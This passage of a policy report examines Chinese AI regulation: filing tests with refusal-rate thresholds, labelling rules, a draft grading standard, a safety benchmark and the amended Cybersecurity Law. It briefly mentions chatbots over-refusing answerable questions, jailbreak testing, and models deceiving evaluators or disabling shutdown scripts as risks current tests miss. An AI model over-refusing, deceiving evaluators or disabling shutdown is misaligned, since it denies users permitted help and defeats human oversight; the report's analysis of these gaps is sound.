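| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These numbers differ in status. The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are in the main text of the standard, while the refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". In TC260-003, the refusal rates were requirements, but the sizes of the keyword list and question banks were only recommendations and could not affect the overall result. Even so, a company about to launch a product has little reason to test whether the CAC would accept a keyword list shorter than recommended.

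Officials can also test a service themselves. GB/T 45654 is meant partly as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, and its second appendix is a checklist for examiners. The examiner inspects at least a tenth of the data-source records, puts questions to the model and interviews the person in charge of intellectual property. Article 19 of the Measures obliges providers to cooperate with inspections and to explain their training data and algorithms. The checklist contains the sample sizes and pass marks in the table above, but it is only reference material, and the Measures set no numbers.

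When a filing is complete, the CAC adds the service to a public list. The provider of a live app must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page. This makes compliance easy to check, since an app store or a competitor can look for the number without knowing anything about the model.

### A chatbot that fails twice

Suppose a company trains a travel chatbot on ten million documents. Its developers are nervous about politics, so they set the filters to refuse anything doubtful. After the first round of tests, they relax the filters and test again.

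| Test | Limit | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items among 4,000 documents checked by people | 160 | 120 | 120 |
| Bad items among 1 million documents checked by software | 20,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Bad answers among 1,000 checked by people | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Bad answers among 1,000 checked by software | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Refusals among 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 | 291 | 284 |
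| Refusals among 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 | 24 | 12 |

In the first round, the chatbot fails because it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer. In the second, it refuses only 4% of them but answers 16 questions it should refuse, one more than the standard allows. Missing one target makes the whole item on output safety non-compliant. To pass, the company has to teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart, for example by training it further on examples labelled by people.

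Because of the limit on refusals, a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Companies have to get the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects, which is harder than blocking them.

A failed test does not automatically end the filing. Under the reporting rules in TC260-003, this company would conclude that it met the requirements "partially" and describe its plan to meet the rest. The CAC then decides whether that is good enough.

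The results are also imprecise. With a sample of 300, a model that refuses only 94% of forbidden questions in the long run would still reach 285 refusals about one time in four. A bigger weakness is that the company writes its own questions. The standard suggests improving the model with a bank of risky test questions and then retesting it, but no provision requires the company to keep a separate, unseen bank for the final assessment. A high score may therefore show only that the model has learned the company's questions, so the regulator's own tests are important.

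### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registrations for another 955 apps and functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. The table also lists the regulator's earlier totals, as reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the lawyers' guide, TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

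| Date | Services filed | Apps registered | New filings per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 30 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 60 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 62 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 67 |

The monthly rate doubled after April 2026, when the CAC began a campaign whose targets included unfiled services. The campaign may have prompted companies to file, but more companies were also launching AI products, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed. Registrations rose even faster towards the end of the period, with 224 in September and October.

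The list covers a wide range of products. The filings of September and October included three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion or character. Foreign brands also file, and Apple Intelligence had completed filing for tablets and laptops by 9 November, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Most of the 1,245 services are probably far from the frontier, since very few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

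A few local offices handle much of the filing work. In January 2026 Beijing had more than 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Yicai's *上海新增2款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported that Shanghai had reached 207 filed services by late September. If one of these offices checked filings more strictly than the others, it would affect many companies.

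The Measures, TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 set no deadline for the CAC to decide on a filing. The CAC publishes notices of completed filings every two months. These omit application dates and the number of refusals, so nobody can use them to calculate the average wait or the share of applicants that fail. A company therefore cannot promise customers or investors a launch date.

### Launching without filing

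The Measures contain no fine of their own, and Article 21 refers first to the penalties in other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes do not cover a breach, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. For services offered from abroad, Article 20 lets the CAC have other authorities take "technical measures", which in practice would mean blocking access.

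朱 and 吕 describe a case from a local inspection. An unnamed company had built a question-and-answer function on a model already on file, and it assumed that the model developer's filing covered its own product. Officials disagreed and told it to complete the necessary procedure and correct the breach. The lawyers do not mention a fine.

Enforcement has mostly come in campaigns. The first phase of a three-month national campaign aimed to remove illegal AI applications (China Daily, 2025). In Shanghai, unregistered AI services were one of six targets, alongside face-swapping and apps that "undress" people in photographs (TechNode, *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms*, 2025). Nationally, officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products by June 2025 (CGTN, *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025).

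The 2026 campaign was larger, and the CAC put failure to file or register first among its targets. By early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total includes products with weak content filters, missing labels or poisoned data, and the CAC did not say how many had only failed to file. The total shows that officials are willing to remove AI products in large numbers, but not how likely they are to catch an unfiled one.

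Private companies do some of the enforcement. During the campaign, Huawei added a check for filings to its app store, so the store may reject an unfiled app before any official has looked at it. For most developers, losing access to a large app store would probably matter more than a warning from the CAC.

### Which risks the tests cover

Filing was not designed to enforce the Framework, and a company can complete a filing without reading it. TC260-003 came out about six months before version 1.0 of the Framework. GB/T 45654 came out after version 1.0, but its reference list includes only the Interim Measures, three national standards and a labelling guide.

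The Framework and the filing requirements overlap. Geopolitechs counts discriminatory output and leaks of personal data among the risks in version 1.0 of the Framework, and a company has to test for both before it files. One could therefore argue that filing already enforces part of the Framework. How large a part depends on the 31 risks that the test questions must cover.

| Group in GB/T 45654 | Number of risks | Fewest questions for each | Fewest questions in total |
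|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern political and social content or discrimination. The company can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 questions as it likes. The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

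A company could meet every minimum in the table without asking a single question about weapons. A careful company might include questions about nerve agents or pathogens under any of three categories in the standard: content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or harms a person's health.

A 90% pass rate also makes sense only for some kinds of harm. An offensive answer to one difficult question in ten is a problem for a chatbot's provider but probably not a disaster. If the chatbot gives correct instructions for making a pathogen once in ten attempts, though, a determined user can get them by asking repeatedly. A useful test for weapons risks would need much stricter limits and examiners who know the subject.

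The standard's cybersecurity requirements mainly protect the model. Providers must look for backdoors, monitor inputs for attacks and fix vulnerabilities in their software, but they do not have to measure whether the model could help someone break into another system. The CAC does take an interest in this kind of misuse. In its account of the 2026 campaign, which Xinhua carried, it praised the developer MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software.

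The tests are less suited to detecting loss of control, because each consists of a question and an answer. Behaviour such as deceiving an evaluator or disabling a shutdown script would appear, if at all, during a longer task in which the model uses tools. To look for it, evaluators have to give the model such a task, record its actions and compare them with what it reports. The standard contains no procedure for doing this.

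In chapter 4, TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as its use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But the assessment had to cover only chapters 5 to 8, so companies did not have to report anything about this passage. When the requirements became a national standard, GB/T 45654, they lost the passage, which was their only one on the gravest risks.

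The standard may leave out frontier risks because most filed services are ordinary apps, and the drafters may have decided that a basic standard for all of them was the wrong place to address those risks. Officials can also ask about weapons in their own tests, whose questions are not in the standard. But under the published requirements, filing makes only the content-safety part of the Framework, and some of its advice on data and security, a condition of market entry. A company can pass without doing anything about the catastrophic risks that the Framework describes.

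### Models outside the procedure

A company has to file only if it offers a service to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the Measures excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. According to 朱 and 吕, the Measures in principle also exclude a closed tool for a company's own employees, though laws on data and personal information still apply. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally for months, even to write code or run experiments, without filing.

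This boundary is reasonable for a rule about public opinion, since a model that nobody outside the company can use will not influence the public. It is much less suitable for the risks of theft or loss of control, which can arise before launch and do not depend on how many people use the model.

The Measures do not mention models released only as downloadable weights, so their position is less clear. Article 2 covers people who use the technology to provide a service that generates content, and Article 22 extends this to services offered through an API. A developer that only publishes weights does neither, so on the ordinary meaning of the words it would not have to file. If it also runs a public chat app on the same model, it has to file the app. Other companies that host the model for the public must file for their own services, but a person who downloads the weights and runs them privately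 does not have to file.

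## How a guideline on AI content labels became mandatory

Labelling of AI-generated content is the clearest completed case of guidance becoming mandatory in Chinese AI policy. TC260 published a non-binding labelling guide in August 2023. A mandatory standard took effect two years later, and by the end of November 2025 officials were removing apps from stores over missing labels.

The duty to label predates the guide. It comes from a departmental rule, the Provisions on deep synthesis, which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. The Provisions require a conspicuous label on content such as swapped faces and imitated voices if the public might mistake it for real. The Interim Measures on generative AI then required providers to label their output in line with those Provisions, according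 to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023), a post on a law firm's blog. Companies therefore had to label content before TC260 told them how, and the method became mandatory later.

| Date | Event | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2023 | Deep synthesis Provisions take effect | Departmental rule |
| 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures take effect | Departmental rule |
| 25 August 2023 | TC260 publishes its labelling guide | Committee technical document |
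| 28 February 2025 | Standards authorities issue GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory standard |
| 7 March 2025 | Four agencies issue the labelling Measures | Normative document |
| 1 September 2025 | The standard and the Measures take effect | |
| 25 November 2025 | CAC acts against a batch of apps | Enforcement |
| 28 April 2026 | CAC announces penalties over three ByteDance products | Enforcement |

The guide is also a year older than version 1.0 of the Framework. The case shows how a TC260 document can become mandatory, but it is not an example of the Framework doing so.

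### From the guide to the standard

TC260 issued a draft of the guide on 8 August 2023 and gave the public only three days to comment, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). TC260 released the final version 17 days after the draft.

The draft asked for a continuous notice such as "AI-Generated" that filled at least 0.3% of the screen or had text at least 20 pixels high. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.3% is about 6,200 pixels, or a strip 20 pixels high and 311 wide. The instruction is specific enough for a designer to follow without legal advice and for an inspector to check by measuring the notice.

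The mandatory standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), covers two kinds of label. Explicit labels are words, sounds or symbols that a user can notice. Implicit labels sit in the file's data, where software can read them. The accompanying Measures, which the CAC published on 14 March 2025 with the *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025), divide the work among several parties:

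1. The company that generates a video adds both labels.
2. The platform where a user posts the video reads the file's metadata. If the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated, the platform displays a notice to viewers and adds its own name and a content number to the file.
3. If the metadata is missing, the platform relies on the user's declaration or on signs of AI generation that it detects itself, and words the notice more cautiously.
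4. App stores ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labelling materials.

A provider may give a user a copy without the explicit label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The Measures also prohibit anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels.

The Measures are a normative document, which ranks below the deep synthesis Provisions. The CAC, two ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued the Measures in a joint notice to provincial offices, whereas the Provisions were issued as a numbered ministerial order. Because of the Measures' lower rank, Article 13 leaves violations to be handled under existing laws and rules. But under Article 11, providers "shall" also meet the requirements of mandatory national standards. The article does not cite a standard by number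 or year, so a revised GB 45438 would apply automatically.

Chinese and foreign commentators agree that these texts built on older law. An expert commentary on the news site Huanqiu describes them as a more detailed and technical version of the 2022 labelling principle. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025) treats them as implementing three earlier regulations.

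### The sanctions

Officials began enforcing the rules within three months. According to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025), they summoned the operators of a batch of apps, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025) dates this action to 25 November. The CAC published another group of cases in February 2026.

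The best-known case, on 28 April 2026, concerned three ByteDance products. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as the video editor Jianying, the Chinese counterpart of CapCut; Maoxiang (Catbox), where users create virtual characters; and Jimeng AI, which generates images and video. Inspectors had found that none of the three labelled AI content effectively. Local offices summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible.

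*The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), GMT8 Press's English version of the CAC's notice, mentions violations of the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling Measures. It does not mention GB 45438 or say which labels were missing, so other companies could learn little from it about how strictly officials read the standard. It also does not mention a fine, and Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. The publicity may have been worse than the warnings for a company of ByteDance's size.

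It is harder to tell how many companies now comply. China produced more than two billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Officials can inspect only a tiny share of these, so they depend on the platforms. In September 2026 the CAC said that the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had stepped up their labelling, as Xinhua reported in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). This is the regulator's account of its own campaign, and it includes no compliance rate. The campaign also dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, but the CAC's Chinese report does not separate labelling failures from pornography, impersonation and other violations.

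### Why labels were easy to harden

An official can check for an explicit label in a minute by opening the app, generating a picture and looking for the notice. This requires no access to the model and no cooperation from the company. Checking is harder once a clip has circulated, because a missing label might mean that someone removed it or that the clip is real. Regulators can avoid this problem by generating the content themselves if they only want to know whether an app complies.

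A departmental rule already required labels, and that rule and higher-ranking laws set the penalties. The standards authorities therefore only had to define a proper label when they issued GB 45438.

The CAC had been policing online content for years. It had local offices, and platforms and app stores were used to following its instructions. The Measures made use of this by giving app stores a part in the checks and requiring providers to submit labelling materials when they file an algorithm or go through a security assessment. A company that ignored the labelling rules could therefore face regulatory problems at several points, including before launch.

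Labelling also places little burden on AI developers, because adding a line of text to a video does not make the model less capable or delay its release by months. The Huanqiu commentary points out that the EU, California and South Korea have adopted labelling rules as well, so Chinese companies that sell abroad would need to build similar functions anyway.

A single case cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. But the filing procedure is also based on a recommended standard, which suggests that the regulator matters more than the standard's formal rank.

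### A draft standard for grading AI applications

The Framework's idea of grading AI risks is at an earlier stage. TC260's secretariat issued a draft standard, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications (Draft for Comments)*, on 15 July 2026, according to Mok (2026). China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) calls it a national standard but does not say whether it is mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T). It is most likely GB/T, because the draft sets out a method and, in China Briefing's account, no minimum level of safety, and because the comparable standard for grading data, GB/T 43697-2024, is also recommended.

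A developer or operator that followed the draft would first classify its application by setting (such as finance or health care), by task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously), and by how capable and autonomous the system is. The Framework also considers the scale of use. China Briefing does not list scale among the draft's three dimensions, though it could still affect how severe a risk is.

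Next, the company would estimate how likely each risk is and how much damage it could do. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. China Briefing translates the five grades as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The overall result is the highest grade that applies.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest drug doses. The developer might grade the risk of a data leak as "general" and the risk of biased advice as "relatively serious". But if it grades the risk of a wrong dose as "major", the whole application is "major". Another developer with an almost identical product might think wrong doses less likely and reach a lower grade. An inspector could question that estimate, but it would be harder to check than the size of a label.

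China Briefing describes no duties that would follow from a grade, and neither it nor Mok names a rule that cites the draft. Officials would need to attach consequences to a grade in another text, for example by requiring an outside test for every application graded "major" or above. Data grading had support from another text from the start, because the Data Security Law already provided for classifying and grading data.

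Sector regulators could attach the missing consequences to a grade, because a bank or hospital regulator has enough power over its own sector to do so. Bodies close to these regulators are already working on the subject. TC260's draft guide of January 2026 on the safe use of AI lists two state banks, as well as data centres under the health, education and emergency ministries, among its drafters. In July 2026 TC260 also sought participants to draft documents on AI applications in finance, health care and broadcasting, according to China Briefing.

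Consultation on the draft probably closed on 13 September 2026, exactly 60 days after the draft came out, which is a normal period for a Chinese national standard. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert, in *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* (2026), both give the deadline as 13 September 2027, and China Briefing takes the 14 months as a sign that the committee expects a lot of input from industry. If the year is a mistake, a final standard could come much sooner than the 2027 deadline suggests.

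The more basic problem for frontier models is that the draft grades applications, so a laboratory that has trained a powerful model but not yet put it to any particular use may have nothing to grade.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing AI models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre said that existing frameworks were inadequate and that industry needed a common testing platform to support compliance.

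The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to see where it fails. They also plan to test for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Jailbreak tests have some bearing on catastrophic risk, because a model that resists jailbreaks is harder to misuse. But they measure the safeguards, not what the model could do if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

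Chen reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654, the standard used for filing. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the lists are the same, the new benchmark will mostly measure content risks again, with better tools. Chen mentions no test of whether a model can help to make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control.

### What tests of dangerous capabilities lack

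To mandate a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, officials would need access to the model before its release and examiners who know biology. The examiners would have to try hard to get useful answers, because a half-hearted attempt would make the model look safer than it is. Officials could not publish the questions as freely as TC260 published the required label size, because companies could train their models on them and malicious users could learn from them. They would also have to decide how much help is too much, which no simple measurement can settle.

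A TC260 guide on testing models for dangerous capabilities would also have a weaker legal basis than the labelling guide, which had an existing duty behind it. The deep synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures do not require developers to run such tests.

The CAC's experience is also less useful here. CSET's translators wrote that the draft of GB/T 45654 was mainly about preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Officials who are good at finding such content may not be able to judge an experiment on pathogens or a cyberattack that lasts several hours.

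These obstacles do not rule out a mandatory standard. In June 2026 the industry ministry finished drafting one on the safety of self-driving systems, proposed to take effect on 1 July 2027, Xinhua reported. Self-driving systems cannot be judged by a quick look either. The draft provides for inspections of the manufacturer's safeguards and safety file, followed by tests to confirm the results. Officials could adapt this combination to frontier models, but the car industry has a long history of product approval and a much clearer idea of what counts as failure. The ministry said the standard was feasible because the technology was maturing and the research base was solid. Tests of dangerous capabilities have not reached that stage.

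An easier first step would be to require developers to run such tests and submit a report. An official can check whether a report exists almost as easily as whether a video has a label. This would be a disclosure duty, which requires a developer to report what it does about a risk but not to make the model safer. Labelling has the same limitation, since viewers learn that a video is artificial but the video doesn't change.

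## The amended Cybersecurity Law and other Chinese statutes

A Chinese ministry would need grounds in a law or a State Council text to require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, or even to report the results. Several statutes might provide those grounds, and regulators could also cite some of them directly against a developer whose model posed a grave risk. One is the Cybersecurity Law, which now has an article on AI and which the CAC cited against ByteDance over labelling.

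The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the amendment on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text contains much less for a company's lawyer than press and official descriptions suggest. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described it as embedding AI governance in a fundamental national security law. China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) reported that a spokesman for the legislature's legal affairs commission said, a few days before the vote, that China would use the amendment to strengthen its monitoring and regulation of AI risks.

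### Article 20, clause by clause

The AI article, Article 20, is in the chapter on "support and promotion". In the English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), its first paragraph has five clauses, and "the state" is the subject of each. The state:

1. supports basic research in AI and the development of key technologies such as algorithms
2. advances the construction of infrastructure such as training data and computing power
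3. improves ethical norms for AI
4. strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and "security supervision"
5. promotes the application and healthy development of AI

In the second paragraph, the state supports new methods of managing cybersecurity and the use of AI to defend networks.

A company cannot breach Article 20. Only its third and fourth clauses concern safety, and they give tasks to the government. The law's penalty provisions list the articles whose breach brings a fine, and Article 20 is not among them. Unlike Article 20, Article 23 imposes duties on network operators. Its first sentence says that the state "implements" a system of graded network protection, and its second lists what network operators "shall" do.

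The legislative committee proposed the AI article after the bill's first reading, according to the committee's report, which is translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. Some legislators, local authorities and members of the public had asked for a response to the rapid development of AI. They wanted support for innovation, better infrastructure and risk prevention. The report does not record anyone asking for duties on developers.

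The article also gives citizens nothing they can enforce. In *評析近期中國將人工智慧納入《網路安全法》對民主、法治與人權的衝擊* (2026), Hung Chin-fu, a political scientist at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, called the article's placement in the Cybersecurity Law highly symbolic and objected that it has no provisions on privacy, the right to know or remedies for people who disagree with a decision.

### What the article can still do

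Article 20 would matter most as a basis for later rules. On a generous reading, "strengthens security supervision" gives the CAC the grounds it needs under Article 91 of the Legislation Law to make developers test their models. On a stricter reading, the clause sets a goal for the state and gives no agency any power. The rest of the law offers some support for the stricter reading. Article 33 directs the State Council to define critical infrastructure, and Article 25 directs the CAC to publish lists of equipment that needs certification, but Article 20 gives no agency a similar instruction. The CAC could avoid the dispute by asking the State Council to issue a regulation, which would need less support from the statute.

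Article 20 also means that government agencies can now cite a statute when they seek money for a testing centre or a larger role in monitoring AI. This could matter a good deal, since officials admit they lack many of the tests they would need.

Article 20 could also affect how officials interpret other articles of the law, which use broad terms such as "security risks". An official could cite it to argue that these terms cover dangerous models. A company could cite it to argue the opposite, because the article also commits the state to promoting AI. In a newspaper article that appears in English in Cowhig's *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (2026), law professor Zou Xuegeng interprets Article 20 as writing into statute a balance between development and security that earlier AI rules had already struck. If Zou is right, Article 20 confirms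 the existing policy and does little to tighten it.

### The duties on network operators

The enforceable part of the law applies to "network operators", meaning network owners, managers and service providers. A network is almost any system of computers that processes information. A laboratory with a training cluster is therefore an operator even if it never offers its model to the public, so the law covers developers that the Interim Measures on generative AI leave out.

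Under Article 23, an operator must name someone responsible for security, protect its network against intrusion and keep logs for at least six months. Article 27 also requires emergency plans, prompt repair of vulnerabilities and incident reports to the authorities. These duties have some value against catastrophic risk because the law defines "network data" broadly enough to include a model's weights, so a laboratory has to protect them from theft.

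But the law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and their data intact. A laboratory with excellent security could therefore train a model that is dangerous to others without breaching either article.

The amendment raised the fines for breaching these duties. "Critical infrastructure" in the table means systems in fields such as energy, transport and finance whose failure could severely endanger the country.

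| What has happened | Ordinary network operator | Operator of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| A breach without harm | Warning and possibly 10,000–50,000 yuan | Warning and possibly 50,000–100,000 yuan |
| Refusal to correct it, or some harm to cybersecurity | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 100,000–1 million yuan |
| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000–2 million yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan |
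| Exceptionally severe consequences | 2–10 million yuan | 2–10 million yuan |

The old law capped fines at 100,000 yuan for ordinary operators and 1 million yuan for critical infrastructure operators. *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), by Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress, links the new maximum of 10 million yuan (about US$1.43 million) only to critical infrastructure. But the top band in Article 61 covers breaches by both kinds of operator, although its one example is critical infrastructure that loses its main functions. An AI developer could probably face the top fine if its breach had a result of that kind, but the fine would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

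Fines depend heavily on harm. If no harm results and an ordinary operator corrects the problem when told to, it pays at most 50,000 yuan. The law is stricter about content. Under Article 69, officials can immediately fine an operator up to 500,000 yuan for failing to remove prohibited information, and up to 2 million yuan in "serious" circumstances. They may also close its website or app. None of these penalties requires them to show a data leak or other damage to a network.

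Article 25 could be a model for stronger rules later because it already requires listed network equipment and specialised security products to pass certification or testing before they are sold. A seller that skips this step can be fined up to five times its illegal gains and, in severe cases, lose its business licence, even if the product has harmed nobody. A general-purpose AI model does not fit easily into either category, though an AI system sold as a security product might.

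The amendment also extended the law's reach abroad. The old version covered foreign attacks on China's critical infrastructure, but Article 77 now covers any foreign activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity. If the consequences are severe, the police ministry can freeze the assets of those responsible.

### The two data laws

The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law in November 2021. The law firm Haynes Boone groups them with the Cybersecurity Law as the core of China's rules on cyberspace and data. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes the two data laws as a backstop for the country's AI rules.

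The Data Security Law requires anyone who handles data to watch for risks, fix weaknesses and report incidents. Companies that hold "important data" must also assess the risks regularly and send the results to the authorities. A regulator would want similar duties for frontier models, but these cover risks to the data rather than what a model has learned from it.

The Personal Information Protection Law has the largest fine of the three, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The fine applies only to violations involving personal information, so a developer could face it for training a model on stolen medical records, but not because its model had learned to write malware from public code.

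### Ethics review

The rules on ethics review come closest to requiring a developer to think about a dangerous model before building it. On 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research and development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a translation. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the text a "guideline", but several of its provisions set out what companies "shall" do.

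The measures apply to work that may pose ethical risks to matters such as life and health or public order, even if the company plans no public service. The company must set up an ethics committee or use an outside review centre. The project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan, and the reviewers normally have 30 days to decide. They consider whether people can control the system and intervene in it, and whether it would cope with extreme situations. They can reject a project, or suspend or end one they approved earlier.

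For a short list of activities, outside experts must check the committee's decision. The list has three entries:

- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks

None of these entries mentions cyberattacks or weapons, though a general-purpose model might fall under the second for other reasons. Officials may also waive the expert check if a filing or approval procedure already covers ethics. If the CAC decided that filing did so, a public chatbot could avoid the outside review even though the published filing tests do not measure dangerous capabilities.

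The other weakness is that the company does most of the review itself. A committee may find it hard to stop a model that its employer has spent a year building. The measures set no fines of their own and refer officials to the Cybersecurity Law, the two data laws and the law on scientific and technological progress. A regulator would therefore have to find a provision in one of these laws that covers the breach, and none clearly covers a careless assessment of a model's hacking ability.

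The measures cite the law on scientific and technological progress as their statutory basis and mention the Cybersecurity Law only for penalties. They could have been the first use of Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, since improving ethical norms is one of the tasks it gives the state, but the ministry evidently did not need that article to make companies set up committees.

It is too early to judge the effect. In May 2026 the ministry started a pilot programme in selected provinces. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted it.

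### Emergency law

The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order. It mentions AI only as a tool for responding to emergencies. The national emergency plan of February 2025, however, lists AI safety among the things that local governments and departments should monitor, along with earthquakes and animal diseases. The plan counts cybersecurity incidents as accidents and puts the central cyberspace office in charge of coordinating the response.

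Some of the law's duties are broad. Article 35 requires every organisation to check regularly for hazards, take precautions and report possible emergencies to the authorities as the rules prescribe. Article 60 requires anyone who notices signs that an emergency may be coming to report them immediately. AI laboratories are not exempt from either duty.

Article 96 lets officials penalize a business only if its failure to take precautions or remove a known danger led to an emergency of at least the "relatively large" grade, the second lowest of four. They can then close the business and fine it up to 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in especially serious cases.

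On 6 November 2026 the legislature amended the Emergency Response Law again, in a package covering 15 statutes. The amendment does not concern AI. It changes one phrase in Article 29, so that departments at provincial level and above must still draw up plans for building the emergency system, but city and county departments no longer have to. It is unrelated to the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the same session ratified, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported.

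### A model that helps with a cyberattack

Suppose a Chinese laboratory tests a new model on a copy of a hospital's network. The model finds an unknown flaw in the firewall and writes a program to exploit it, which few human attackers could do. No one has yet used the model to attack a real hospital.

| Provision | Before an attack | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics measures | Reviewers can suspend the project | Officials can look for a penalty in another statute |
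| Emergency Response Law, Articles 35, 60 and 96 | Duty to look for hazards and report warning signs | Fine or closure if a failure led to a large enough emergency |
| Cybersecurity Law, Articles 23, 27 and 61 | Small fine if the laboratory's own security is weak | Larger fine if that weakness caused harm |
| Cybersecurity Law, Articles 24 and 62 | Order to deal with a risk in a product, and a fine for refusing | Fine of up to 10 million yuan |
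| Cybersecurity Law, Articles 29 and 66 | Fine of up to 1 million yuan for supplying attack tools or knowingly helping an attacker | The same, or prosecution |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | Officials summon the head of the company and demand changes | The same |

While the model stays in the laboratory, the duty to report is the most useful one to a regulator, but whether it applies is uncertain, because the laboratory could argue that a successful test is not a sign of a coming emergency. The firewall flaw is easier to deal with legally than the model that found it. Article 28 requires anyone who publishes information about vulnerabilities to follow national rules, and they can be fined for a breach even if it causes no harm.

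Once the laboratory releases the model, Article 24 becomes relevant. It requires a provider that discovers "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in its product to act immediately, inform users and report to the authorities. The article probably does not cover the model's ability to break into hospitals. A regulator would argue that this ability is one of the "other risks". The developer would answer that the article is about products that attackers can exploit, and that this model works as intended. The wording favors the developer, since "other risks" follows two terms for flaws in the product itself.

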